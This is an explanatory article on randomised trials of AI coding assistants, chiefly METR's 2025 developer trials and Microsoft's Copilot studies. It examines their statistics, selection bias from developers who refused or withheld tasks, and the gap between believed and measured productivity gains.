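The figure of 3.6 hours depends heavily on what counts as use. The researchers counted people as regular users if they used Copilot in more than half of the weeks, and the two estimates imply that access raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. If less frequent users also saved time, the formula attributes their savings to the regular users. The study's abstract gives a smaller saving of two hours a week in the second half of the trial, but for a different group, the 80% of licensed staff who used the tool.

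Neither figure is an estimate of uplift. The researchers could not see what people wrote, so they could not measure its quality, and they do not know what people produced in the time they saved. Access saved 1.3 hours, about 3% of a 40-hour week, and some of that was the workers' own time, since email outside normal hours also fell.

### Variation, colleagues and control groups

Even with thousands of participants, these trials can miss effects that a firm would care about, because developers' output varies so much. At Microsoft, developers completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a *standard deviation* (the typical distance from the average) of about 1.5. Developers completed none in most weeks, but the records show one completing 892 in a single week. Accenture's developers averaged 0.13 a week, or about one every two months. Cui and colleagues reduced the variation by capping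 extreme values and comparing each developer with their own earlier output, but what remains is the main reason their intervals are so wide.

Colleagues can affect one another's results. A developer with Copilot might share what they learn with someone in the control group, which would make the tool's benefit look too small. The developer might also send that person more code to review, leaving them less time to write their own, which would make the benefit look too large. Assigning whole teams reduces both problems, but teammates' output tends to rise and fall together, so a team of six provides less information than six people assigned separately. The 1,130 Microsoft developers assigned by team made up only about 180 teams.

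Some benefits may appear only when most of a team has the tool. In the Microsoft 365 trial, people changed how they handled email, which they could do alone, but not how long they spent in meetings, which would need agreement from others. For half of the participants, fewer than about 12% of their close colleagues had a licence. Changes were not significantly larger among participants with more licensed colleagues. But even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence on average, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when everyone has one.

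People in the control group sometimes use AI anyway. In the Microsoft trial, ten developers in the control group started using GitHub Copilot before they were supposed to, and the trial ended early because others wanted it too. The formula for the effect of use can account for this if the firm records who used the tool, but it doesn't account for the use of other AI tools. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months into the trial, and any developer could have asked it for code. To the extent that the control group did so, the trial measured what Copilot added to ChatGPT rather than to unaided work.

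These trials also take a long time to run and publish. Microsoft's began in September 2022, and by the time the results reached a journal, developers were using agents that could write and test a whole change by themselves. The effect of these agents could be larger or smaller than 26%, because they can do more of the work but also change which tasks people attempt and how much code someone has to check. A firm repeating the trial with a current agent would have to find several hundred developers willing to work without one for months.

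## The 2025 trial that randomised tasks within each developer

A trial needs far fewer people if each of them works both with and without AI. In METR's trial of early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly chose, for each task, whether they could use AI. The 246 tasks they completed took 19% longer on average when they could use it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so AI probably slowed these developers down, though perhaps by very little.

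### Recruiting developers and timing their tasks

METR looked for participants through its own contacts, online forums and the contributor lists of popular open-source projects. Becker and colleagues report that 51 developers filled in an initial survey, and that about 20 had enough experience with their project and were able to take part. Several dropped out early. METR also excluded the work of three developers, two because their projects had paused and one because of widespread cheating.

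The remaining 16 had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, a project was about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code.

METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against paying for each finished task, which might have tempted them to split tasks up or lower their standards. Hourly pay gave them no financial reason to hurry, but this was true with and without AI.

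Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split large tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Otherwise they had to work without generative AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

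The developers defined the tasks before randomisation, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the AI tasks into smaller ones, as they could in a trial that counts pull requests.

METR gave the developers Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI chat window, AI autocomplete and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. It trained them in a 30-minute call and later sent some of them tips. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading models at the time.

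When developers finished a task, they submitted the code to their project, where another developer usually reviewed it. They then reported how long they had actively worked on the task before and after the review. If they waited three days for a reviewer and then spent 20 minutes on corrections, they reported 20 minutes for the time after the review. Most developers also recorded their screens, which let METR check the reported times and look for forbidden use of AI.

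### Calculating the 19%

A simple comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, of 34%. But by chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. The developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, about 9% longer than the 106 minutes they forecast for the other tasks. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives 1.23, a slowdown of 23%, so the difference in difficulty accounts for much of the gap between 34% and 19%.

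Becker and colleagues corrected for difficulty with a *regression*, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others fixed:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and α is a constant. δ describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and the error term covers everything else that affects how long a task takes. So β is the difference in log time between tasks with the same forecast that differ only in whether AI was allowed. Adding β to the log of a time multiplies the time by e^β, so the proportional change in completion time is e^β − 1. The estimate of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

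This works even if the forecasts are inaccurate, as long as they distinguish long tasks from short ones. They did so fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. If a developer always takes twice as long as they predict, the error affects both groups of tasks alike, because they made their predictions before they knew which tasks would allow AI.

Becker and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on their choices:

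| Change to the analysis | Extra time with AI |
|---|---|
| None (the main estimate) | 19% |
| Leave out 25 early tasks that METR randomised by another method | 20% |
| Keep only developers who left no assigned task unfinished by accident | 21% |
| Keep only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Use the length of screen recordings, where available, as the time taken | 25% |

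The last figure is close to the 24% that the reported times give for the same tasks, so misreported times do not seem to explain the slowdown. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, the researchers had to estimate the time spent after review. Even when they assumed an extra hour for one group's unreviewed tasks and none for the other's, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

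These checks make a mistake in the calculation unlikely, but they don't rule out bad luck, since they all use much the same tasks.

### Precision from few people

Suppose one developer takes an hour for a typical task and another takes three hours. If only the first is randomly assigned AI, a useless tool will appear to cut completion time by two-thirds. A trial that assigns AI by developer therefore needs enough developers for the fast and slow ones to balance out. If each developer instead does half their tasks with AI, researchers can compare those tasks with the same developer's other tasks.

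The forecasts increase precision further. They reflect both the difficulty of each task and the developer's speed, because slow developers tend to forecast longer times. Becker and colleagues found that adding a separate term for each developer to the regression explained little more of the variation. A correlation of 0.6 means that forecasts account for about 36% of the variation in times. If this is also roughly true on the log scale, 246 tasks with forecasts provide about as much information as 385 without.

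But giving the 16 developers more tasks can't show how AI affects other developers. The main confidence interval treats the tasks as independent and mostly reflects uncertainty about the effect on these particular developers. Becker and colleagues defend this by saying that they did not choose the developers at random. They also tried a method that allows for a different draw of developers, which gave a somewhat wider interval. The main interval starts at +2%, so a little widening would be enough to include zero.

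We can learn even less about any one developer from the trial. Its interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 for β. With 15 tasks from one person, the standard error would be about four times as large. Even if AI made no difference to that person, their AI tasks could easily appear to take from about half as long to nearly twice as long as their other tasks. AI seemed to slow down 12 of the 16 developers and speed up the other four, but chance could have produced much of this variation.

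Switching between tasks also has problems. The developers knew when they could use AI, and might have worked harder without it to outdo the AI. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, argues that such rivalry would probably fade as the novelty wore off, and the slowdown persisted. The developers also chose the order of their tasks, so they could have saved the AI tasks for when they were tired. None reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out.

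### Possible causes of the slowdown

The developers were free to ignore AI, so in principle it should never have slowed them down. In the interview *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker told McKenzie that the first data seemed unbelievable and that the team watched many hours of recordings looking for a fault in the experiment. They mostly saw developers using the tools sensibly.

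Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They judged that five probably contributed, six probably did not, and the evidence on the other ten was unclear. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations reliably.

One of the five likely causes of the slowdown is that the developers were too optimistic about AI. They believed it was making them faster, so they had little reason to stop using it. This explains why they kept using AI, but not why it slowed them down.

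Familiarity with the code is a better candidate for that. For the second half of the tasks, developers rated how experienced they were with that kind of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks that needed little documentation. One developer who had never used a feature of the version-control system Git estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, thought an agent had no chance of doing better there. The developers gave their ratings before the coin flip, so the results could not have influenced them, but Becker and colleagues still call the evidence moderate.

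The evidence for two of the other likely causes comes mostly from what developers said. They reported that AI did worse in large, complicated projects, where it sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. They also said it lacked knowledge nobody had written down, such as why a strange line of code was needed to keep older data working. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial had no brand-new projects for comparison.

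The last of the five is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. All said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem, then deleted the result and wrote the code by hand.

The developer who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript project that reproduces much of a web browser, later published an account of taking part. Cursor's agent kept breaking the project's conventions for tests, even though there were many examples in nearby folders. After several rounds of better instructions, it could write three or four acceptable tests in a row, but then it would go wrong and the developer had to start a new session. The agent was also poor at following web standards, which are almost computer code. It seemed to rely on old versions from its training, and at one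 point it kept adding a constant that was not in the current standard. The developer sometimes enjoyed these tasks more with AI, but did not think they went faster.

The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. METR labelled 143 hours of video and analysed the 74 recordings that were good enough. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% reviewing and cleaning up AI output, about 4% waiting for it, and some time writing instructions. They were also idle slightly more often. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, reviewing and waiting would take about 15 minutes, a large part of the extra 19. But AI also saved some time on coding, so other things must have taken longer too.

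These shares may not be typical of the whole trial. METR labelled shorter recordings first, and Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from this analysis. Becker and colleagues classed waiting as an unclear cause of the slowdown because only a minority of developers said they waited a long time.

The trial may also have encouraged developers to use AI too much. According to Newman, developers who said they used AI as normal did 70 of the tasks, those who said they were experimenting with it did 119, and those who said they used it as much as possible did 57. AI slowed the first group down less than the others, but did not speed it up. Becker and colleagues saw no clear difference between the groups.

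Some developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, points out that a tired programmer can still ask an agent to fix a bug and check the result. AI could then help someone get more done in a week even if each task takes longer, and a trial that times individual tasks would miss that gain. Developers also wrote more code per task with AI, which could mean that their work was more thorough or just that their code was more verbose.

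Becker and colleagues found little support for several explanations that would have undermined the trial:

- **Forbidden use of AI:** They found AI in only 3 of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks that did not allow it. Cheating of this kind would normally hide a difference between the groups anyway.
- **Ignoring AI:** Developers used no AI in about 16% of the labelled recordings where they could have, which might hide a benefit but can't explain a slowdown.
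- **Unfinished tasks:** Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, mostly because the tasks proved too hard or were no longer needed, and they said that AI had nothing to do with it.
- **Outdated models:** Most of them used models that were among the best available at the time.

### Practice with Cursor

The most common criticism of the trial is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and suggested that the trial mainly measured the slowdown from learning it.

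Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied to Willison that earlier studies had found gains among developers who had similar or less experience with their tools. More than 90% of the METR developers had experience prompting language models, and most outside reviewers had considered prompting the important skill before anyone knew the result. The experts who predicted a large speed-up also knew how little experience the developers had with Cursor.

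The first of these replies is only partly convincing. The earlier studies tested tools such as Copilot's autocomplete, which may need less practice than an agent. A beginner can ignore a poor suggestion in a second, but may spend half an hour trying to fix an agent's failed attempt.

If the developers were slower only because they were still learning Cursor, the slowdown should have shrunk as they practised. Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did, and the result barely changed. They also saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of using Cursor.

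The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use was about 25% faster with AI, and many critics, including Willison, cited this as a sign that experience matters. But after the paper appeared, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks moves the estimate for the experienced group from about 25% faster to roughly no change. This leaves little evidence that long practice helps, though two people are far too few to rule it out. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn.

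Experience with AI can also distort the comparison in the other direction. Rush pointed out that people who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at programming without it. A trial would then measure a larger speed-up, even if their work with AI had not improved.

The participants disagreed about how much skill mattered. Quentin Anthony took 38% less time with AI, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). He thought the others' problem was less a lack of ability than a habit of treating AI as a "magic bullet". With so few tasks per person, though, luck could also explain much of his result. The jsdom developer had little experience with agents before the trial, but thought that Cursor's agent was easy to learn and that the size of the project and the unreliable output mattered more. Some participants already had experience with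 AI. Burckhardt, in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, describes having early access to OpenAI's models in 2020.

### Unusual projects and a small sample

Becker told McKenzie that the setting was "extremely weird". Few programmers know a million lines of code as well as these developers did, and few projects have such strict standards for accepting code. Goedecke adds that nearly all of the named projects were libraries or compilers, which other programmers build on. An AI might write acceptable code for a start-up's prototype dashboard long before it can for the Haskell compiler.

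METR largely agrees with this criticism. Becker and colleagues write that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The results are therefore compatible with the Copilot laboratory experiment, which found a large gain when freelancers wrote a small program from scratch. But they conflict with the broader belief that a tool that does well on such tasks will also speed up experts on their own projects.

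Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, called the trial's error bars "made up", though he found its observations of how developers worked interesting. He objects to error bars in general unless they are part of a clear rulebook, such as one a regulator might use to approve a product. Even readers who accept error bars more widely can doubt that we learn much about programmers in general from an interval based on 16 volunteers. The interval is more defensible for the narrower question of how AI affected these developers' tasks, because METR assigned the tasks at random.

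METR had stronger statistical evidence that developers had misjudged AI's effect than that AI had slowed them down. This was partly why it considered leading with the misjudgement, as it explained in August (METR, 2025). It put the slowdown in the title of its main chart because it was confident that it had measured a real effect, and worried that playing it down would mislead people if its own view of AI was too optimistic. The slowdown was awkward for METR, which had recently published research showing that AI agents could complete software tasks that take people an hour or two.

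### A result about early-2025 tools

The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. Newman notes that none of them had adopted the new coding agents such as Claude Code, and that they generally worked with AI on one task at a time. METR's trial did not test running several agents at once, which the jsdom developer thought offered the best hope of a speed-up because it wouldn't matter if one got stuck for half an hour.

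Becker and colleagues already had signs that the tools might soon improve. In preliminary tests, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to tasks from these projects by themselves, but they left out documentation or tests, or broke the projects' style rules. A developer would still have had to fix those problems, so a model that could also handle them might save much more time.

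In February 2026, METR wrote that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. It based this mainly on conversations with developers in its follow-up trial. It considered the trial's data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had changed.

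## Selection of participants and tasks in the follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. It kept the basic design, in which developers worked on their own open-source tasks and AI was allowed on a randomly chosen subset of them. Ten of the original 16 developers returned and 47 new ones joined. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR has data on more than 800 of their tasks, from 143 projects.

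METR recruited the new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

| Group | Developers | Change in completion time | 95% confidence interval | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

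Readers have misread the −18% in both directions. *Vibe Coding* says the follow-up left the original developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", which would be true only if −18% meant tasks took 18% longer. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that treated the figure as an established 18% boost.

The trial does not establish a gain, since both of its intervals include zero. The difference between returning and new developers could easily be due to chance. The evidence of a change since the first trial is stronger. If the two trials are independent, chance alone would seldom produce a gap as wide as that between +19% and −18%. But the second figure excludes six of the original 16 developers. AI seemed to speed up four of the 16 even in early 2025, so the average could have shifted partly because of who came back.

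Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part as they didn't want to work without AI. They also blamed the lower pay and the difficulty of timing people who run several agents at once. METR still assigned the submitted tasks at random, but the problem was which developers and tasks entered the trial, and which tasks developers then left unfinished.

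### Developers who refused to work without AI

METR found it harder to recruit and keep participants after many open-source developers adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025. A growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR would pay them for tasks they had chosen themselves. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but replied, "I really like using AI!" METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot that compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI.

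When developers refuse to take part, the trial's average covers only those who agree. Suppose AI saves three-quarters of developers 10% of their time and the rest 50%, for an average of 20%. If everyone in the second group refuses, METR will measure a saving of 10%. Recruiting more developers from the first group would only make that figure more precise.

Refusals lower the estimate only if AI speeds up the people who refuse more than it does those who take part. The people who refuse probably expect a larger speedup, but the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about this. Some may refuse because AI makes work less tiring, whether or not it makes them faster. Others may be out of practice at coding by hand, a possibility Becker and colleagues raised in the first trial. AI would then save them a lot of time, but partly because they had become slower without it.

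The new developers saved only an estimated 4% of their time, which is a little puzzling. Participants in the first trial had said that AI did worse in large, complicated projects, so the new developers, who came from smaller and newer ones, should have gained more from it. METR's explanation would fit if the keenest users of AI on those projects had declined to join. The result could also be due to chance, or project size may matter less than developers thought. Nobody timed the people who declined, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

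### Tasks kept out of the lottery

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One of the new developers avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

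A developer has a clear reason to withhold a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Outside the trial, they would use AI and finish it in 2 hours. If they submit it, a coin flip decides whether they can use AI, so the task takes 11 hours on average. METR would pay an average of $550, or about $61 for each of the 9 extra hours, compared with $183 at the first trial's rate. If AI only shortens a 2-hour task to 1.8 hours, submitting it adds an average of 6 minutes and earns the developer an average of $95.

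The pay cut therefore matters most for the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR thinks developers withheld tasks mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed. METR had already observed in its analysis of Claude Code transcripts that this kind of trial was getting more expensive because people give up more by working without AI.

To see how much withholding can matter, suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks, each of which takes 10 hours by hand. AI reduces the time by 5% for 60 of them and by 60% for the other 40. The true saving is:

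0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%

Now suppose the developers withhold half of the tasks that AI speeds up most. The trial contains 60 tasks with a saving of 5% and 20 with a saving of 60%, so METR would measure:

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 60% ≈ 19%

| Share of the AI-friendly tasks withheld | Measured saving | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 1.37 |
| A quarter | 23% | 1.30 |
| Half | 19% | 1.23 |
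| Three-quarters | 13% | 1.15 |
| All | 5% | 1.05 |

Each of these figures is correct for the tasks in the trial. The error comes from applying them to all of the developers' work.

The table compares average hours. A regression on the logarithm of time, like the one in METR's first trial, gives equal weight to each task's proportional change. Here it would show savings of about 33% with every task included and 23% with half of the AI-friendly tasks withheld, so withholding tasks lowers the estimated savings by a similar amount under either method.

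Selection can also hide progress. Suppose a better model comes out, and AI now saves 75% on the 40 AI-friendly tasks instead of 60%. The true saving rises from 27% to 33%. But if the developers like the new model so much that they withhold three-quarters of those tasks instead of half, the measured saving falls from 19% to 15%. METR expects this kind of bias to grow as models improve, so a series of such trials could show AI becoming less useful when it was in fact becoming more useful.

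### Tasks abandoned after the coin flip

Some developers in the second trial were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a different problem, because random assignment no longer guarantees that the finished tasks in the two groups are alike.

The direction of the bias depends on which tasks developers abandon. If they give up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks without AI will be short, and AI will look less helpful than it is. Becker and colleagues had considered this as a possible cause of the slowdown in the first trial. If developers instead skip small, dull tasks when they can't use AI, it will look more helpful than it is.

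METR seems to have reused its regression from the first trial, which removes some of this bias by comparing tasks with similar forecasts. Losing a task that the developer expected to take ten hours does little harm, since the regression accounts for the shorter forecasts of the tasks that remain. But it can't correct for the loss of a task that was forecast to take two hours and turned out to need ten. Such tasks may well be common among the abandoned ones. In the first trial, the most common reason for deliberately dropping a task was that it had proved too hard.

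Abandoning a task that suits AI does not necessarily bias the estimate. Suppose the developers in the earlier example submit all 100 tasks, then abandon half of the AI-friendly tasks assigned to be done by hand. The finished tasks without AI still average 10 hours, because every task takes that long by hand. The tasks with AI still include the full mix and average 7.3 hours. METR would therefore measure the correct saving of 27%. If the developers had instead withheld half of the AI-friendly tasks before the coin flip, METR would have measured 19%.

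One developer finished no tasks without AI, so METR can compare this person's tasks only with other people's. If this developer tends to beat their own forecasts for reasons unrelated to AI, the difference will appear in the regression as an effect of AI. Researchers can avoid this by adding a separate term for each developer, but this developer's tasks would then provide no direct evidence about AI's effect.

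Unfinished tasks were less of a concern in the first trial, where the two groups had similar numbers of them. Even so, the estimated slowdown varied with which developers were included. It rose to 42% when Becker and colleagues excluded the three developers who had unfinished tasks without AI, and was 21% when they excluded everyone with any unfinished task. With so few developers, much of this variation could be due to chance.

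### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on AI's true effect on these developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the full update, stating that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". Since the intervals include zero, that claim depends heavily on the argument about selection and on what developers told METR in interviews.

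The argument concerns bias, so it does not imply that AI saves the returning developers at least 18%. The estimate for the submitted tasks could be too high by chance. If AI actually saves only 5% on those tasks, it could save 10% across all the developers' work, which is still well below 18%.

The trial's design is a good reason to expect bias in the direction METR describes. Developers who are allowed to use AI can still ignore it, so they have no reason to withhold a task because AI would be useless for it. They have a reason to withhold a task only if they would hate to do it without AI. If developers can tell which tasks AI helps with, the missing tasks should be ones where AI would save more time.

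The first trial provides some evidence that developers can roughly rank tasks by how much AI will help. Their forecasts were far too optimistic on average, but AI slowed them down less on tasks for which they had predicted larger savings. On tasks for which they had predicted a saving of at least a third, AI neither slowed them down nor saved them time, so it is risky to assume that a withheld task would really have taken 2 hours with AI instead of 20.

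The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for the same pattern in METR's public data from the second trial. TFD estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

TFD also fitted a model in which AI's effect varies by developer. Such a model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, especially if the person did few tasks, so that a lucky run does not look like a large effect. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%.

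These differences are consistent with METR's argument, but they are weak evidence for it. TFD did not calculate their uncertainty, and chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference. Chance could account for the gap between 5% and 12%.

TFD then made a rough allowance for selection by supposing that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It assumed that the missing tasks had savings about 7 percentage points higher (the difference between 12% and 5%) and that the missing developers resembled the one with the largest estimated saving. These assumptions gave an overall saving of about 20%, or a speed-up factor of 1.25. TFD deliberately chose them to favour a large effect, and warned that no such calculation can truly correct for unobserved tasks.

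Assuming that half the work is missing may well overstate the missing share. But TFD based its estimate of the savings on tasks that developers were willing to submit. If developers withheld the tasks on which AI saves 90%, even the most promising submitted tasks are a poor guide to the missing work, and 20% is not an upper limit.

The estimate could also be too high for other reasons. If developers submitted many of the AI-friendly tasks they took on only once they had agents, the measured saving would be closer to what Cunningham and Whitfill call new-task uplift. That saving could exceed value uplift even though the trial missed some other AI-friendly tasks.

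Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI. If they wrote fewer tests with AI, part of the time saved came from doing less, and if they wrote more, the trial missed part of the benefit. METR judged these problems less severe than the refusals and withheld tasks, which seems reasonable, but it did not measure how large they were. The lower-bound claim is more convincing for the time saved on everything these developers now do than for the value of their work.

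### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can also calculate how far the missing data could move the estimate in each direction. Becker and colleagues did this in the first trial for tasks nobody had reviewed, by adding an hour to one group's times and nothing to the other's.

METR could treat abandoned tasks the same way. Suppose each group has 400 tasks. Developers with AI finish all 400, in 94 minutes on average. Developers without AI finish 360, in 100 minutes on average, and abandon 40. AI then appears to save 6% of the time. If each abandoned task would have taken 300 minutes, the average without AI would be 120 minutes, and AI would save 22%. If each would have taken only 30 minutes, the average would be 93 minutes, and AI would make tasks about 1% longer. So losing a tenth of one group's tasks can change the result from a substantial saving to none. Developers forecast task times before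 the coin flip, so METR could choose more realistic extremes, such as a third of the forecast and three times the forecast.

For withheld tasks, the calculation is:

true saving = (1 − m) × saving on submitted tasks + m × saving on withheld tasks

Here m is the withheld tasks' share of the time that all the work would take by hand. AI can't save more than 100% of the time on any task, which gives an upper limit. There is no equivalent limit in the other direction, since a bad tool could double or triple the time, so researchers have to assume one. A saving of zero is a natural choice if people stop using a tool that doesn't help, although the developers in the first trial did not. With TFD's estimate of 6% for the submitted tasks, the true saving would be:

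| Withheld share of time by hand (m) | AI saves nothing on withheld tasks | AI saves 60% on them | AI saves 100% on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 3% | 33% | 53% |

METR's survey does not provide a value for m, because it gives the share of developers who withheld some tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, and all developers had the same number of tasks, the trial would be missing only 10% of the tasks. METR argues that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

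That reassurance is weaker if the withheld tasks are long. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. Withholding the long task removes a tenth of the tasks but 20 of the 38 hours of work by hand. METR would then measure no saving, when the true saving across all ten tasks is 47%. However, the developer might never have done the 20-hour task by hand. It would then be a Cadillac task, and the 18 hours saved would overstate its value.

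METR could narrow these bounds by finding out what else the developers worked on during the trial. Open-source projects publish their code changes, so researchers could at least count the changes that were never included in the randomization and ask developers how long each would have taken without AI.

The same calculation can be applied to the developers who did not return. Ten of the original 16 returned, and AI saved them an estimated 18% of their time. If all 16 do similar amounts of work and AI saves the other six no time, the average saving for the whole group is about 11%. If it saves them 60%, the average is 34%, and if it still slows them down by 19%, the average is 4%. These averages are calculated as if the 18% were exact, but METR's interval for the ten who returned runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

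## Expectations and self-reported gains

In a drug trial, the control group can take a sugar pill that looks like the medicine, so patients in both groups have the same expectations. It is hard to create a similar placebo for AI assistance, because programmers can see whether an assistant is writing code for them. Participants in the Copilot and METR trials always knew when they had AI, and many had firm opinions about how much it helps.

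An *expectation effect* is a change in behaviour or reporting that comes from what participants believe about AI. Some change how fast or well people work, so they would bias a trial even if researchers timed every task. Others change only what people say about their work, which matters most for surveys.

### Beliefs that change performance

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes with or without AI. A developer who is excited about the tool might concentrate harder when using it and finish in 95 minutes, so AI would appear to save 5% of the time. A developer who resents losing the tool might take 105 minutes without it, and AI would again appear to save about 5%. But a developer who wants to beat the AI might finish in 95 minutes by hand, so AI would appear to slow the work by about 5%.

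Of these three, only rivalry could help explain the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial. People may also try less hard with AI, and one developer told Becker and colleagues that he hadn't really thought about some of the problems when he used it. Someone who relaxes with AI during a trial will probably do the same in their normal work, so an employer would want the estimate to include the effect of reduced effort.

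Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of belief by telling people that an AI is helping them when it isn't. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, 2022) analysed results from 75 people who each unscrambled two sets of 40 five-letter words. For one set, the researchers told participants that an AI was watching their faces through a webcam and adjusting the difficulty to their stress level, but nothing was adjusting it.

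Participants expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 in both conditions (61.2% with the sham AI and 60.8% without). On average, they predicted their score with the AI correctly and underestimated their score without it. They still rated the AI condition more favourably afterwards. In an earlier experiment with 255 people, Kosch and colleagues found no significant effect on scores either.

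A moderate placebo effect is still possible. The results for the 75 people imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 percentage points worse to 6 points better with the sham AI, and 6 points would mean solving a tenth more puzzles. People who expected more from the AI also tended to do better with it (a correlation of 0.28). Their expectations may have helped them, but practice could also explain the correlation. Half of the participants did the AI set second, and those who improved during the first set may have both expected and achieved a higher score on the second.

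A later experiment did find a small effect on performance. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked people which of two letters it was. In half of the 400 rounds, a sham AI supposedly used electrodes on their skin to adjust the pace to their stress. With the sham AI, people responded about 1% faster (604 milliseconds on average instead of 611) and were right 90.1% of the time instead of 89.4%. Practice had a larger effect, making people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment.

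Kloft and colleagues told about half of their 64 participants that the AI had made earlier users worse at the task and more stressed, but these participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up with 90 people, those who had to pass a test on the warning before continuing still expected to be faster with the AI, but no longer expected to get more answers right. So researchers can't rely on a discouraging briefing to cancel out participants' optimism.

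In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary mouse, which the researchers sometimes described as AI-assisted. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but their performance and their later ratings of it did not change significantly. The study was too small to detect an effect like the one Kloft and colleagues found.

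Belief alone therefore seems to have little effect on short, simple tasks, and it seems unlikely to explain a gain as large as the one in the Copilot laboratory experiment. It might matter more in a two-hour programming task, where people have more freedom to slow down or work harder, but these experiments did not include tasks that long.

### The gap between believed and measured gains

METR's early-2025 trial provides stronger evidence that beliefs distort what people report. Before starting their tasks, developers forecast that AI would reduce completion time by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had reduced completion time by 20%, but the measured time was 19% longer with AI. In terms of speed, they thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when the measured factor was 0.84.

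Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Becker and colleagues described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered most of them up to $50, and the rest up to $100, for an accurate forecast. The economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

The screen recordings suggest that the developers reported their time on each task accurately. But to estimate AI's overall effect at the end, they had to remember those times and guess how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

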